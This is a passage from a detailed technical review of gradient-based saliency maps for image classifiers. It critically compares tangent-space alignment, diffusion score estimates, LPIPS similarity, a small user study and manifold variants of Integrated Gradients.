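Some of this structure would appear in the tangent part of any map, even a random one, because every tangent part is a weighted sum of the same ten decoder derivatives. The negative regions around the 3 are better evidence about the classifier, because they would appear there in a random map only by chance.

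The pictures also make the maps look more structured than they are, because Bordt and colleagues rescaled the tangent and orthogonal parts to the same length before displaying them. In the raw gradient, the orthogonal part is on average about three times as long.

### Estimating the score of the data distribution

The score of the data distribution is $\nabla \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability density of images. Like a saliency map, it has one entry per pixel value. But if real images lie on a thin surface, the density is zero off that surface, and its logarithm is undefined there. Researchers therefore add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the images, which gives the noisy images a density $p_\sigma$ that is positive everywhere.

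A denoiser makes it possible to estimate the score without ever computing the density. The density of a noisy image *x* adds up the contributions of all the clean images *y* that could have produced it:

$$p_\sigma(x) = \int p(y)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\, y, \sigma^2 I)\,dy$$

Differentiating the Gaussian multiplies it by $(y - x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p_\sigma(x)$ then gives

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - x}{\sigma^2} \approx \frac{D(x;\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

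Here $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is the average of the clean images that could have produced *x* when noise was added, weighted by how probable they are. This average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, so a network *D* trained to remove noise learns to approximate it. If a pixel has the value 0.6, *D* returns 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the score for that pixel is −0.1/0.25, or −0.4, so the image would become more probable if the pixel were darker. *Manifold Induced Biases for Zero-shot and Few-shot Detection of Generated Images* (2025) traces the formula to Miyasawa (1961).

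Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, contain such a denoiser. Srinivas and colleagues took theirs from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022). They set $\sigma$ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and to 1.2 for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. This is a lot of noise, since Karras and colleagues put the standard deviation of the image data at 0.5.

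Srinivas and colleagues chose these noise levels because they made the estimated score look best, before comparing it with any gradients, so the reference picture was selected partly for its appearance. As $\sigma$ grows, the ideal denoiser's output approaches the average of the whole dataset, and the score approaches a faint negative of the photograph. People would recognise the object in that negative, but only because it reproduces the photograph.

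Srinivas and colleagues compare the classifier's gradient with the score of the image distribution, which is the gradient of its log density. The ideal comparison would be with the gradient of the best possible classifier, but nobody has one for photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret had partly justified this substitute by interpreting class scores as log densities, which makes the gradient of a class score the score of the distribution of images in that class.

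For ImageNet, Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradient for the predicted class with a diffusion model that takes the class into account. For CIFAR-10, they summed the gradients for all ten classes and used a diffusion model that ignores the class. Strictly, the gradient of the overall density would weight each class by its probability, but using the gradient for a single class on CIFAR-10 led to the same conclusions.

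### LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity

Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradient and the score using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They chose it because a pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss differences that people notice. For example, blurring a photograph changes the pixel values little but the appearance a lot.

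LPIPS feeds both pictures through an image classifier, here an older network called AlexNet, and compares the activations inside it. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), a survey, gives the formula as

$$\text{LPIPS}(a,b) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(F^l_{hw}(a) - F^l_{hw}(b)\right)\right\rVert^2$$

At each position *h*, *w* of layer *l*, the activations *F* are a list of numbers, one for each feature the layer detects. The formula subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight from $w_l$ and adds up the squares. It then averages over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions and sums over the layers. Identical pictures score 0. Srinivas and colleagues plot 1 − LPIPS, so higher values mean greater similarity.

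The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small piece of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 of these judgements, plus about 29,000 from a second test, where people said whether two pieces were the same. LPIPS matched people's judgements much better than older formulas did.

All these judgements concerned photographs with distortions such as blur, noise and compression. Gradient maps look different from all of these, so LPIPS may not match human judgements of gradients as well as it matches judgements of photographs. Zhang and colleagues also used pieces of only 64 by 64 pixels so that people would judge low-level similarity rather than the meaning of the scene. LPIPS can therefore indicate whether a gradient resembles the score in texture and edges, but not whether a person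 would recognise an object in it. Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to compare the gradients of models trained to be robust in different ways and to different degrees, not to compare saliency methods.

### How the score relates to the tangent space

Under some assumptions, the score of the data distribution lies in the tangent space, and the two measures should then favour similar maps. Bordt and colleagues' derivation starts from an image *x*, the nearest point *m* on the manifold, and the distance *r* between them. It assumes that the density of class *c* depends on *m* and falls off with *r* in the same way everywhere:

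$$p(x \mid c) = h(r)\,q_c(m), \qquad \log p(x \mid c) = \log h(r) + \log q_c(m)$$

Moving straight away from the manifold changes *r* but not *m*, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold comes only from *h*. If *h* is a bell curve, $h(r) \propto e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, this part is $-r/\sigma^2$. On the manifold, $r = 0$, so this part is zero and the score lies entirely in the tangent space.

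Away from the manifold, the part of the score that points back towards it can be much larger than the part tangent to it. Suppose the tangent part has length 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1. At a distance of 0.05 from the manifold, the part pointing back has length 5, and the fraction of the score in tangent space falls from 1 on the manifold to 0.20. If $\sigma$ and the distance are both ten times smaller, the part pointing back has length 50 and the fraction is 0.02.

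Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, derived a more exact version for weak noise:

$$\log p_\sigma(x) = -\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log q(m) + H(x) + \text{constant}$$

Only the first term contains the factor $1/\sigma^2$, so with little noise the score points mostly back to the manifold and only weakly toward the more common images on it. The term *H* depends on the manifold's curvature, which the simpler derivation ignores. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the gradient of such a correction can have both tangent and orthogonal components.

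Curvature can undo the result even on the manifold. Suppose the clean images are spread evenly around a circle of radius *R*. With weak noise, the density peaks slightly inside the circle, in line with a formula in *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* (2026). On the circle, the score points at the centre and has length about $1/(2R)$. It has no tangential component, because every point on the circle is equally probable. The argument works best where the manifold is nearly flat or where the density changes quickly along it.

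Bordt and colleagues propose a way to remove the pull. They suggest that a class score should match not the log density of its class but

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} = \log q_c(m) - \log q(m)$$

The factor $h(r)$ is the same for every class, so it cancels from the ratio, which then depends only on the nearest point on the manifold. The curvature term also cancels if all the classes share one manifold. When the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the ratio proportional to the probability of class *c* given the image, which is what an ideal classifier would output.

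Dividing by $p(x)$ subtracts the same function, $\log p(x)$, from every class score. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that such a change leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers could therefore give the same probabilities for every image even if the gradient of one lies in the tangent space and that of the other is almost perpendicular to the manifold. This means that neither measure depends only on how a model classifies images.

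### The signal manifold

The tangent space includes realistic changes to the background, which may have nothing to do with the class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. They define the signal as the smallest set of pixels that leaves the rest statistically independent of the label. The signal manifold is the surface formed by the signal parts alone.

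They proved that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie on this narrower surface. The gradient of its log probability for class *c* is

$$\nabla \log P(c \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \sum_j P(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, and each score has one number for the animal and one for the background. If the score is (2, 3) for dogs and (−1, 3) for cats, and the probability of a dog is 0.6, the weighted average is (0.8, 3). Subtracting this from the dog score gives a gradient for "dog" of (1.2, 0). The background number is zero because the background is equally probable with either animal.

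The score for dogs, (2, 3), still contains the background, which is the larger part in this example. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, but the score they use for comparison doesn't isolate that manifold. The fraction in tangent space doesn't isolate it either, because an autoencoder reproduces backgrounds along with objects. To study the difference between signal and background directly, Srinivas and colleagues built a dataset in which the letter "A" appears at random above or below a handwritten digit, so they knew which pixels were irrelevant.

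Some datasets have no useful division into signal and distractor. In images of ordinary handwritten digits, the background is empty and the whole digit is informative. In datasets with many varied classes, the background often helps predict the label. For example, if a dataset mixes everyday photographs with pictures of deep space, a black sky is a good clue to the label. An ideal classifier would then use the background, and its gradient could highlight the sky as well as the object.

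## The direct comparison of raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Bordt and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients bring a saliency map closer to real images. They measured the fraction in tangent space for the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient on six datasets. They report that the raw gradient was the least aligned of the four on every dataset.

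SmoothGrad did not help on one of the six datasets, and Integrated Gradients' gain on at least two seems to come from multiplying by the image. Simpson and colleagues later repeated the comparison and found that the raw gradient did better than Integrated Gradients on digits and small photographs.

### Six datasets and four maps

For each dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on images from an autoencoder. They then computed all four maps from the score of the class the network predicted.

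| Dataset | Classes | Network | Test accuracy | Best-aligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 10 | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | over 99% | Input × Gradient |
| MNIST256 | 10 | ResNet18 | – | – |
| EMNIST128 | 60 | VGG | – | SmoothGrad |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | VGG16 | 94.1% | Input × Gradient |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | ResNet18 | 89% | SmoothGrad |
| Retina scans | 2 | ResNet18 | 92% | SmoothGrad |

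A dash marks an unstated value. EMNIST128 contains handwritten letters and digits enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels. The X-ray classifier separates healthy chests from those with pneumonia, and the retina classifier separates healthy eyes from eyes with any degree of diabetic damage. Both medical networks were first trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

Bordt and colleagues give the average fraction for only two of the four methods, the raw gradient and Input × Gradient. On MNIST32, the averages were 0.31 and 0.40 respectively, against a chance level of 0.10. On the CIFAR10 images from their user study, they were 0.27 and 0.43, against a chance level of 0.22. No averages are published for SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, so readers have to estimate the size of their improvement from curves that show how the fraction varies from image to image.

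Measured by squared length, the share of the map that lies in the tangent space rises from roughly 10% for the raw gradient to 16% for Input × Gradient on MNIST32, and from roughly 7% to 18% on CIFAR10. Even the best-aligned map on each dataset therefore lies mostly outside the tangent space, so adding it to an image would mainly change the image in unrealistic ways.

The maps may not beat chance on the chest X-rays, because the chance level could be either 0.20 or 0.35. The order of the four methods is the same at both levels, so SmoothGrad leads either way.

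Bordt and colleagues also show example maps with the fraction printed underneath. For a picture of a frog, they point out that Input × Gradient covers the whole frog, while the other maps cover parts of the frog and some background. On an X-ray, SmoothGrad marks a region near the lungs and the raw gradient doesn't. They write that the raw gradient "wrongly" focuses on the pupil in a retina scan, though they probably mean the optic disc, since these scans show the back of the eye. Calling this wrong assumes that the classifier didn't use that region, which nobody had checked. A network can learn to rely on a part of the eye that a doctor would ignore.

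These example pictures are also heavily processed. The published code rescales each map to the range 0 to 1. It then takes the values above 75% of the maximum, blurs them with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and gives the blurred part 80% of the weight in the final picture. A CIFAR10 image is 32 pixels wide, so unless Bordt and colleagues enlarged the maps first, the blur spreads each highlight over much of the image. The fraction under the picture describes the map before this processing, not the picture shown.

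### Where SmoothGrad did not help

SmoothGrad seems to have improved alignment over the raw gradient on five of the six datasets. Bordt and colleagues write that all three alternatives improve on the raw gradient "on every single dataset", but in the next paragraph they write that SmoothGrad improves on it for MNIST256, "unlike on the original MNIST32 dataset". These statements conflict, and the count of five relies on the second because it is more specific.

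The repeated runs on MNIST32 support this reading. In nine of the ten runs, the methods ranked in the same order as in the original experiment, with Input × Gradient first. In the tenth, no method seemed to beat the raw gradient. The 2023 workshop version by Bordt and colleagues repeats the claim about all datasets but leaves out the exception and the repeated runs.

Only the MNIST32 experiment was repeated. SmoothGrad's lead on the letters, the X-rays and the retina scans rests on one autoencoder and one classifier for each dataset. In one of ten attempts on MNIST32, a different random start alone removed every method's advantage, so some of these leads could also be due to chance.

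SmoothGrad failed on the small digits of MNIST32 but beat the raw gradient on MNIST256, an enlarged version of the same dataset. Bordt and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad's ranking depends on the dimension of the problem.

Dimension could plausibly matter. Shifting an enlarged digit changes about 64 times as many pixel values, so a realistic change moves the image about eight times as far. Random noise of the same strength still moves the image by the same small amount within the ten tangent directions. SmoothGrad therefore averages over a narrower range along the manifold, relative to the size of realistic changes, and should preserve more of the slope there. However, the experiment changed the classifier as well as the dimension. The small digits went to a four-layer network and the enlarged ones to a ResNet18 with different training settings. Running both networks on both sizes would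 have separated the effect of dimension from that of the classifier.

The amount of noise could matter just as much, but Bordt and colleagues don't report it or the number of noisy copies they averaged. Simpson and colleagues used a noise level of 0.02 with 25 copies and present these settings as following the earlier study. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is 2% noise, far below the 10 to 20% that Smilkov and colleagues recommended when they introduced SmoothGrad.

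So little noise may barely change a map. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the score had a fast ripple off the manifold with $w = 40$, and the raw gradient was (2, 4), with a fraction in tangent space of 0.45. At a noise level of 0.02, the second entry shrinks only to

$$4\,e^{-(40 \times 0.02)^2/2} \approx 2.9$$

and the fraction rises to 0.57. At 0.05 it would have been 0.97. If Bordt and colleagues did use 0.02, their experiments may understate what SmoothGrad can do for alignment, and its failure on MNIST32 may say more about the setting than about the method. More noise could also make things worse, by taking gradients where the classifier has never seen an image. A plot of the fraction against the noise level would answer this, but neither study includes one.

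Later work cites the alignment result without these qualifications. *How to track your tangent space* (2026), which concerns the geometry of activations inside neural networks, summarises the result by saying that gradient attributions are "strongest when manifold aligned". But the experiments measured the direction of each map and didn't relate that direction to the strength of the attributions. Bordt and colleagues are more careful, writing that they don't claim any particular method works especially well and that they want to develop a criterion for judging explanations.

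### How much of the gain for Integrated Gradients comes from the image

Input × Gradient differs from the raw gradient only in the multiplication by the image, so its higher fraction must come from there. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients adds one more step, and the maps fit into a small grid:

| | Not multiplied | Multiplied by the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image only | Raw gradient | Input × Gradient |
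| Gradient averaged along the path | Not measured | Integrated Gradients |

On MNIST32 and CIFAR10, Input × Gradient had a higher fraction than Integrated Gradients. If we start from the raw gradient and multiply by the image, the fraction goes up. If we then replace the gradient with the average along the path, it goes down again, though it stays above the raw gradient. On these two datasets, then, the multiplication accounts for the whole gain of Integrated Gradients, and the averaging that gives the method its name works against it. (This assumes a black baseline with the value 0. Bordt and colleagues don't state which baseline they used.)

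Averaging along the path could lower alignment. Alignment is measured against the tangent space at the original image, but most of the averaged gradients come from darker versions of that image, where the tangent space may differ.

For the letters and the medical images, Bordt and colleagues say only that SmoothGrad came first. Averaging along the path may have helped Integrated Gradients on those datasets. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply gradients by the input, so where it beats the raw gradient, the improvement must come from the classifier's gradients on noisy copies of the image. Its results on those datasets are therefore better evidence about gradients than any result for Integrated Gradients or Input × Gradient.

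The missing entry in the grid would be easy to fill in. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) already reports maps from Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication, though for a different purpose and without measuring the tangent space. For a digit classifier trained on random labels, these maps looked random and showed almost no structure from the image, while maps made with the multiplication still visibly depended on the input. The multiplication alone can therefore supply visible structure, though a properly trained classifier might give better maps without it, since this one had learned nothing general about digits.

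A second control would replace the gradient with random numbers and multiply those by the image. This gives the chance level that Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients ought to beat. If the random numbers are independent and have equal variance, the squared chance level is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i^2\, h_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel *i*, and $h_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much a change in that pixel alone overlaps with realistic changes. The values of $h_i$ add up to *k*, the number of tangent directions. If every pixel is equally bright, the formula gives the ordinary $k/d$. The level rises if the bright pixels also vary in realistic ways.

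Handwritten digits probably meet this condition, because the corners of the picture are always black. Suppose the strokes of a digit cover 150 of the 1,024 pixels, all of them white, and the values of $h_i$ on the strokes add up to 5 of the total of 10. The chance level then rises from 0.10 to $\sqrt{5/150} \approx 0.18$. The raw gradient's average of 0.31 is about three times the old chance level, while the 0.40 for Input × Gradient would be only 2.2 times the new one. With these invented but reasonable numbers, multiplying by the image raises the fraction but lowers the map's advantage over random numbers.

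Photographs have no permanently black border, so the chance level should rise less on CIFAR10. The increase there, from 0.27 to 0.43, is also larger. Multiplying a gradient by a photograph may do more than mask out an empty background, but there is no way to tell without the control. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) already describes multiplying images by random vectors to see how such products behave when the gradient is random. Adding the projection onto the tangent space, which the control requires, would take only a few more lines of code.

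### What 30 students preferred

The claim that better-aligned maps look better to people rests on a user study by Bordt and colleagues. They emailed students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning, and 30 took part. The study took less than five minutes and was unpaid. The instructions did not mention explanations, classifiers or manifolds. Participants saw two pictures at a time and could choose either one or answer that both were similar.

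| Comparison | Decisions | Preferred the less aligned | Preferred the more aligned | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient and Input × Gradient, CIFAR10 | 300 | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| Orthogonal and tangent parts of a map, MNIST32 | 600 | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Two maps of the same digit, MNIST32 | 600 | 143 | 315 | 142 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 1% level, but the comparisons differ greatly in what they can show about saliency methods.

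In the CIFAR10 comparison, participants saw a blurry image with a label such as "horse" and chose which of two versions, both marked in red, better highlighted the object. Input × Gradient won by six to one. But multiplying by the image can copy the horse's outline into the map, which helps to highlight the horse whatever the classifier does. The edge detector in Kapishnikov and colleagues' tests also highlighted objects this way, without using the classifier. Participants might also have preferred random numbers multiplied by the photograph to random numbers alone.

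These 300 decisions cover only 15 images, about 20 decisions per image, and the images may not be typical. Their fractions for Input × Gradient averaged 0.43, near the top of the range of about 0.15 to 0.45 in the CIFAR10 curves that Bordt and colleagues plot for all the methods. If the 15 images came from the upper end by chance, the usual difference between the two methods is smaller than the one the students judged. The red highlights suggest that the study used the same blurred display as the published examples, although Bordt and colleagues don't say so.

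The 580 to 0 result is the least informative about classifiers, even though it looks the most impressive. The tangent part of a random vector would probably have won almost as clearly, because it also has visible structure. The participants did confirm that the autoencoder's directions look structured, which is a useful check on the autoencoder.

The instructions may have made this result even more one-sided. They used a picture of randomly placed red and blue dots as an example of "unstructured" and a picture containing the letter "A" as an example of "structured". The orthogonal parts also consist of scattered red and blue spots, so participants had just learned to call such pictures unstructured.

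The third comparison matches the hypothesis most closely, because it used whole maps with a modest difference in alignment. Each pair consisted of two randomly chosen maps of the same digit, with average fractions of 0.32 and 0.38. When participants expressed a preference, they called the better-aligned map more structured about 69% of the time (315 decisions to 143). They saw no difference in almost a quarter of all decisions. This is decent evidence that the fraction tracks something people can see, even over a gap of 0.06.

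Participants may again have been responding to the multiplication by the image. On MNIST32, Input × Gradient tends to have the highest fraction, and its maps have a completely blank background if the image background has the value 0. A blank background makes a map look tidy. If many of the winning maps were multiplied by the image and many of the losing ones were not, participants could have followed the background without responding to alignment in any other way. Comparing maps from a single method would avoid this problem, for example by testing whether SmoothGrad maps with a high fraction look more structured than SmoothGrad maps with a low one.

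For the same reason, the study doesn't establish that people prefer SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients to the raw gradient. The random pairs in the third comparison must have included some maps from those methods, but Bordt and colleagues don't report the choices separately by method. They conclude that people perceive better-aligned maps as more "structured and explanatory". But they didn't ask participants whether a map explained anything, and they asked about highlighting the object only with Input × Gradient.

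### A second study with a different order

Simpson and colleagues wanted to find better baselines for Integrated Gradients, and along the way they measured the usual ones. They used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR10 and a collection of faces with different expressions (FER2013). The usual baselines included an all-zero image, uniform noise, Gaussian noise and the image that lies as far as possible from the original. They compared these with the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and Input × Gradient:

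| Dataset | Integrated Gradients with the usual baselines |
|---|---|
| MNIST | Less aligned than the other three methods |
| CIFAR10 | Less aligned than the other three methods |
| Fashion-MNIST | The zero baseline is comparable to the other three methods |
| FER2013 | Similar to the other three methods, except that uniform noise is worse |

On digits and CIFAR10, this contradicts Bordt and colleagues, who found Integrated Gradients better aligned than the raw gradient on both.

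Simpson and colleagues also plot a chance level, and on CIFAR10 Integrated Gradients with the usual baselines falls below it. They draw the line at 0.22, but the correct level for their squared measure is 0.047, and this mistake probably explains the below-chance result.

Falling below the line at 0.22 doesn't show that Integrated Gradients does badly. Squaring the CIFAR10 averages from the first study, by Bordt and colleagues, gives about 0.07 for the raw gradient and 0.18 for Input × Gradient. Both values are below the line, yet both maps beat chance, and Input × Gradient is the best-aligned map in that study.

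But the mistake doesn't explain the change in order. Squaring two positive numbers never changes which one is larger, so on any single image the raw gradient beats Integrated Gradients on the squared measure exactly when it does on the original. The two studies do disagree, and neither explains why.

One possible cause is the scaling of the pixel values. Training programs often subtract the average brightness from every image, so 0 stands for a shade of grey. The zero baseline is then a grey picture, and multiplying by the image blanks out the grey pixels instead of the black ones. On digits, this would keep the background in the map and remove much of the benefit of multiplying. Differences between the autoencoders or the classifiers could also change the order. Bordt and colleagues state neither their scaling nor their baseline, so readers can't tell whether both groups computed the same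 version of Integrated Gradients.

Both studies, however, found Input × Gradient better aligned than Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits and CIFAR10. In Simpson and colleagues' study, this holds for the zero baseline, where the methods differ only in that Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path. Two groups have thus independently found that this averaging reduces alignment on these images, which is a firmer result than any on whether Integrated Gradients is better aligned than the raw gradient.

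The second study provides less support for SmoothGrad. Simpson and colleagues discuss it together with the raw gradient and Input × Gradient and don't describe any advantage over the raw gradient. With a noise level of 0.02, SmoothGrad's maps may have been almost the same as the raw gradient's.

### Does the raw gradient beat chance on real photographs?

Bordt and colleagues report that the raw gradient lies closer to the tangent space than a random vector does on all six datasets. The margin is small for CIFAR10 (0.27 against 0.22), and an experiment by Srinivas and colleagues suggests that it may disappear on other versions of the same images.

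Their experiment measured the fraction indirectly. They took ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, changed each image by a fixed distance in a random direction either within the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. For classifiers with little or no robust training, the output changed more in the perpendicular directions. This held across several training methods, each with ten random starts.

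For small changes, this result implies a limit on the fraction. Let $g_T$ be the part of the gradient in the tangent space and $g_N$ the part perpendicular to it. A step in a random direction spreads over all the directions available, *k* of them in the tangent space and $d-k$ outside it. The expected squared change in the score is therefore proportional to $\lVert g_T\rVert^2/k$ for a tangent step and $\lVert g_N\rVert^2/(d-k)$ for a perpendicular one. If the perpendicular step has the larger effect, then

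$$\frac{\lVert g_N\rVert^2}{d-k} > \frac{\lVert g_T\rVert^2}{k} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{\lVert g_T\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert} < \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

The right-hand side is the chance level, which is 0.20 for the 128 tangent directions that Srinivas and colleagues used. The raw gradients of their ordinary classifiers would then be less aligned than random vectors, in contrast to the 0.27 in the earlier study.

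The argument isn't conclusive. The changes to the images had a finite size, and the output combined all ten classes, while a saliency map concerns only one. One study used a ResNet18 and the other a VGG16. The most interesting difference is that Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on blurry reconstructions from the same autoencoder that defined the tangent space, whereas Srinivas and colleagues apparently used the original photographs. A classifier that relies on texture the autoencoder can't reproduce will have gradients outside the autoencoder's tangent space.

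If this is the reason, the alignment results describe classifiers of reconstructed images better than classifiers of photographs. It would also change how to interpret the comparison between methods. SmoothGrad might look better aligned on photographs because it suppresses the classifier's response to texture. That would bring the map closer to what the autoencoder can produce, but whether it brings the map closer to real images depends on whether they contain that texture.

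### The score of the data distribution, ImageNet and transformers

No published study appears to have compared SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps of ordinary classifiers with the score of the data distribution. Srinivas and colleagues come closest. They include the clear appearance of SmoothGrad maps among the phenomena they want to explain, because such a map is the gradient of a smoothed model. But in their experiments they compared the score with the plain gradients of classifiers they had trained to be robust in various ways.

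One of those ways was to train on noisy images. A good result for a classifier trained this way doesn't imply a good result for SmoothGrad on an ordinary classifier, and the same is true of the networks that Kaur and colleagues tested.

The experiment would need little new work, because the same visual similarity measure could compare the score with a SmoothGrad map instead of a gradient. Integrated Gradients would again need a control. At the high noise levels that Srinivas and colleagues chose, the estimated score may contain something like a faint negative of the photograph, so a map multiplied by the photograph could resemble the score simply because both contain the same outlines. The control would be to run the same test on random numbers multiplied by the photograph.

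There also seem to be no published measurements of tangent-space alignment for the four maps on ImageNet or on vision transformers. The largest images in the comparison by Bordt and colleagues are the retina scans, which are the size of a typical ImageNet input but look much alike and fall into only two classes. Their only photographs of everyday objects are 32 pixels wide. Srinivas and colleagues used ImageNet, but again only with the gradients of robust models.

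Better autoencoders might now make the larger measurement possible. Peng and colleagues estimated tangent spaces for 64 × 64 pixel pictures of faces with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It compresses each picture to 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 numbers, which gives a chance level of $\sqrt{256/12{,}288} \approx 0.14$. They measured only the gradients of face-recognition models, without SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. If the autoencoder compresses larger pictures by the same factor, a 224 × 224 pixel photograph becomes 3,136 numbers and the chance level stays at 0.14, low enough to distinguish good maps clearly from random ones. The main obstacle is computation, since the method of Bordt and colleagues takes one backward pass for each of the photograph's 150,528 pixel values. Computing the derivatives forwards from the compressed numbers would take 3,136 passes instead.

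Bordt and colleagues compared only convolutional networks. Transformers should be tested separately because smoothing seems to affect them differently. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made the maps of a convolutional network with ReLUs much less grainy but hardly changed those of a vision transformer. If smoothing hardly changes a map, it can't much improve the map's alignment with the tangent space either.

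## Integrated Gradients with paths and baselines closer to real images

Bordt and colleagues suggested that explanation methods should align their maps with the image manifold. Three later versions of Integrated Gradients are designed to stay closer to this manifold. Two change the path from the baseline to the image, and the third changes the baseline.

A straight line between two realistic images usually leaves the manifold. The midpoint between an image of a 7 on the left and one of a 7 on the right shows two grey 7s, whereas along a path on the manifold a single white 7 would slide across. At 5% of the way along a straight line from black, every pixel value lies between 0 and 0.05, and few training photographs can look like that. These dark images matter a lot because most of the rise in the class score tends to come early on the path, as Miglani and colleagues found.

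### A shortest path through a generative model

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) replaced the straight line with a shortest path on a manifold learned with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is an autoencoder whose training also pushes the codes towards a bell-curve distribution, so that codes between those of real images tend to decode into plausible pictures. The paper's VAE compresses the 110,592 values of a 192 by 192 colour picture into 9,216 numbers.

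The path starts as a straight line between the code of the baseline and the code of the image, divided into short steps $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_T$. Gradient descent then moves the intermediate codes to reduce the energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2\,\delta t}\sum_{i} \lVert D(z_{i+1}) - D(z_i)\rVert^2$$

where *D* is the decoder and $\delta t = 1/T$. The energy is low when the pixels change little, and evenly, from one decoded picture to the next. Each update is

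$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \frac{\lambda}{\delta t}\, J^{\top}\left(D(z_{i+1}) + D(z_{i-1}) - 2D(z_i)\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size and *J* contains the decoder's derivatives at $z_i$. The update moves each picture towards the average of its two neighbours, while keeping it among the pictures the decoder can produce. The published gradient has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint, since it would lengthen the path. The procedure stops after at most 300 rounds. The saliency map is then the sum, over the decoded pictures, of the classifier's gradient multiplied by the change in pixel values along the path.

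Zaher and colleagues tested this on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. In an example with a dog, the area around the nose appears first and the rest of the face follows. The classifier's output rises gradually instead of rising sharply and then levelling off. They judge the resulting maps clearer than those of plain Integrated Gradients, but they base this on example pictures. They didn't ask other people to judge the maps, and they didn't measure the fraction in tangent space.

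Their numerical tests concern stability and accuracy. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. Infidelity is the average squared error when the map is used to predict how the output responds to changes in the image. Lower is better for both:

| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
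| Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also tested attacks that change an image imperceptibly so that the classifier's output stays the same but the Integrated Gradients map imitates the map of another picture. They compared the maps before and after the attack using a measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Across three networks and both datasets, plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.35 to 0.48 and the manifold version scored 0.71 to 0.91.

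This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the attacker targeted plain Integrated Gradients. An attacker who knew about the VAE might do better, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for their method could appear. They also point out that the VAE removes small perturbations when it encodes the image. Some or all of the stability could come from this cleaning rather than from the shape of the path. Passing the attacked image through the VAE and then applying plain Integrated Gradients would show how much of the stability comes from cleaning alone.

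Manifold Integrated Gradients requires a lot of preparation. Zaher and colleagues trained a VAE for each dataset and then trained the classifiers on its reconstructions, so their experiments don't cover the more common task of explaining an existing classifier of photographs. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a rival method, notes that in its own version of Manifold Integrated Gradients both ends of the path are reconstructions. The attributions in such a map can therefore at best add up to the difference in score between the two reconstructions, not between the photograph and the baseline.

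It is also unclear how realistic a path from a black image can be. Black images are not part of the natural variation in pictures of pets, and the VAE could not reproduce them until Zaher and colleagues added black and white images to its training data. The decoder turns any code into a picture, even codes between "black" and "dog", where there was no training data. The energy measures only how much the pixels change, so it does not favour more probable pictures.

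### A realistic path can give an unrealistic map

Simpson and colleagues object that keeping the path on the manifold doesn't put the map in the tangent space. A two-pixel image is enough to prove them right. Suppose a real image contains one unit of light, which can slide from the second pixel to the first. The manifold is then the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with tangent direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Let the class score be $x_1 - x_2$, with gradient (1, −1).

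In this example the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space, and so does every step of the path. But the map multiplies the two entry by entry:

$$(1,\,-1) \odot (1,\,-1) = (1,\,1)$$

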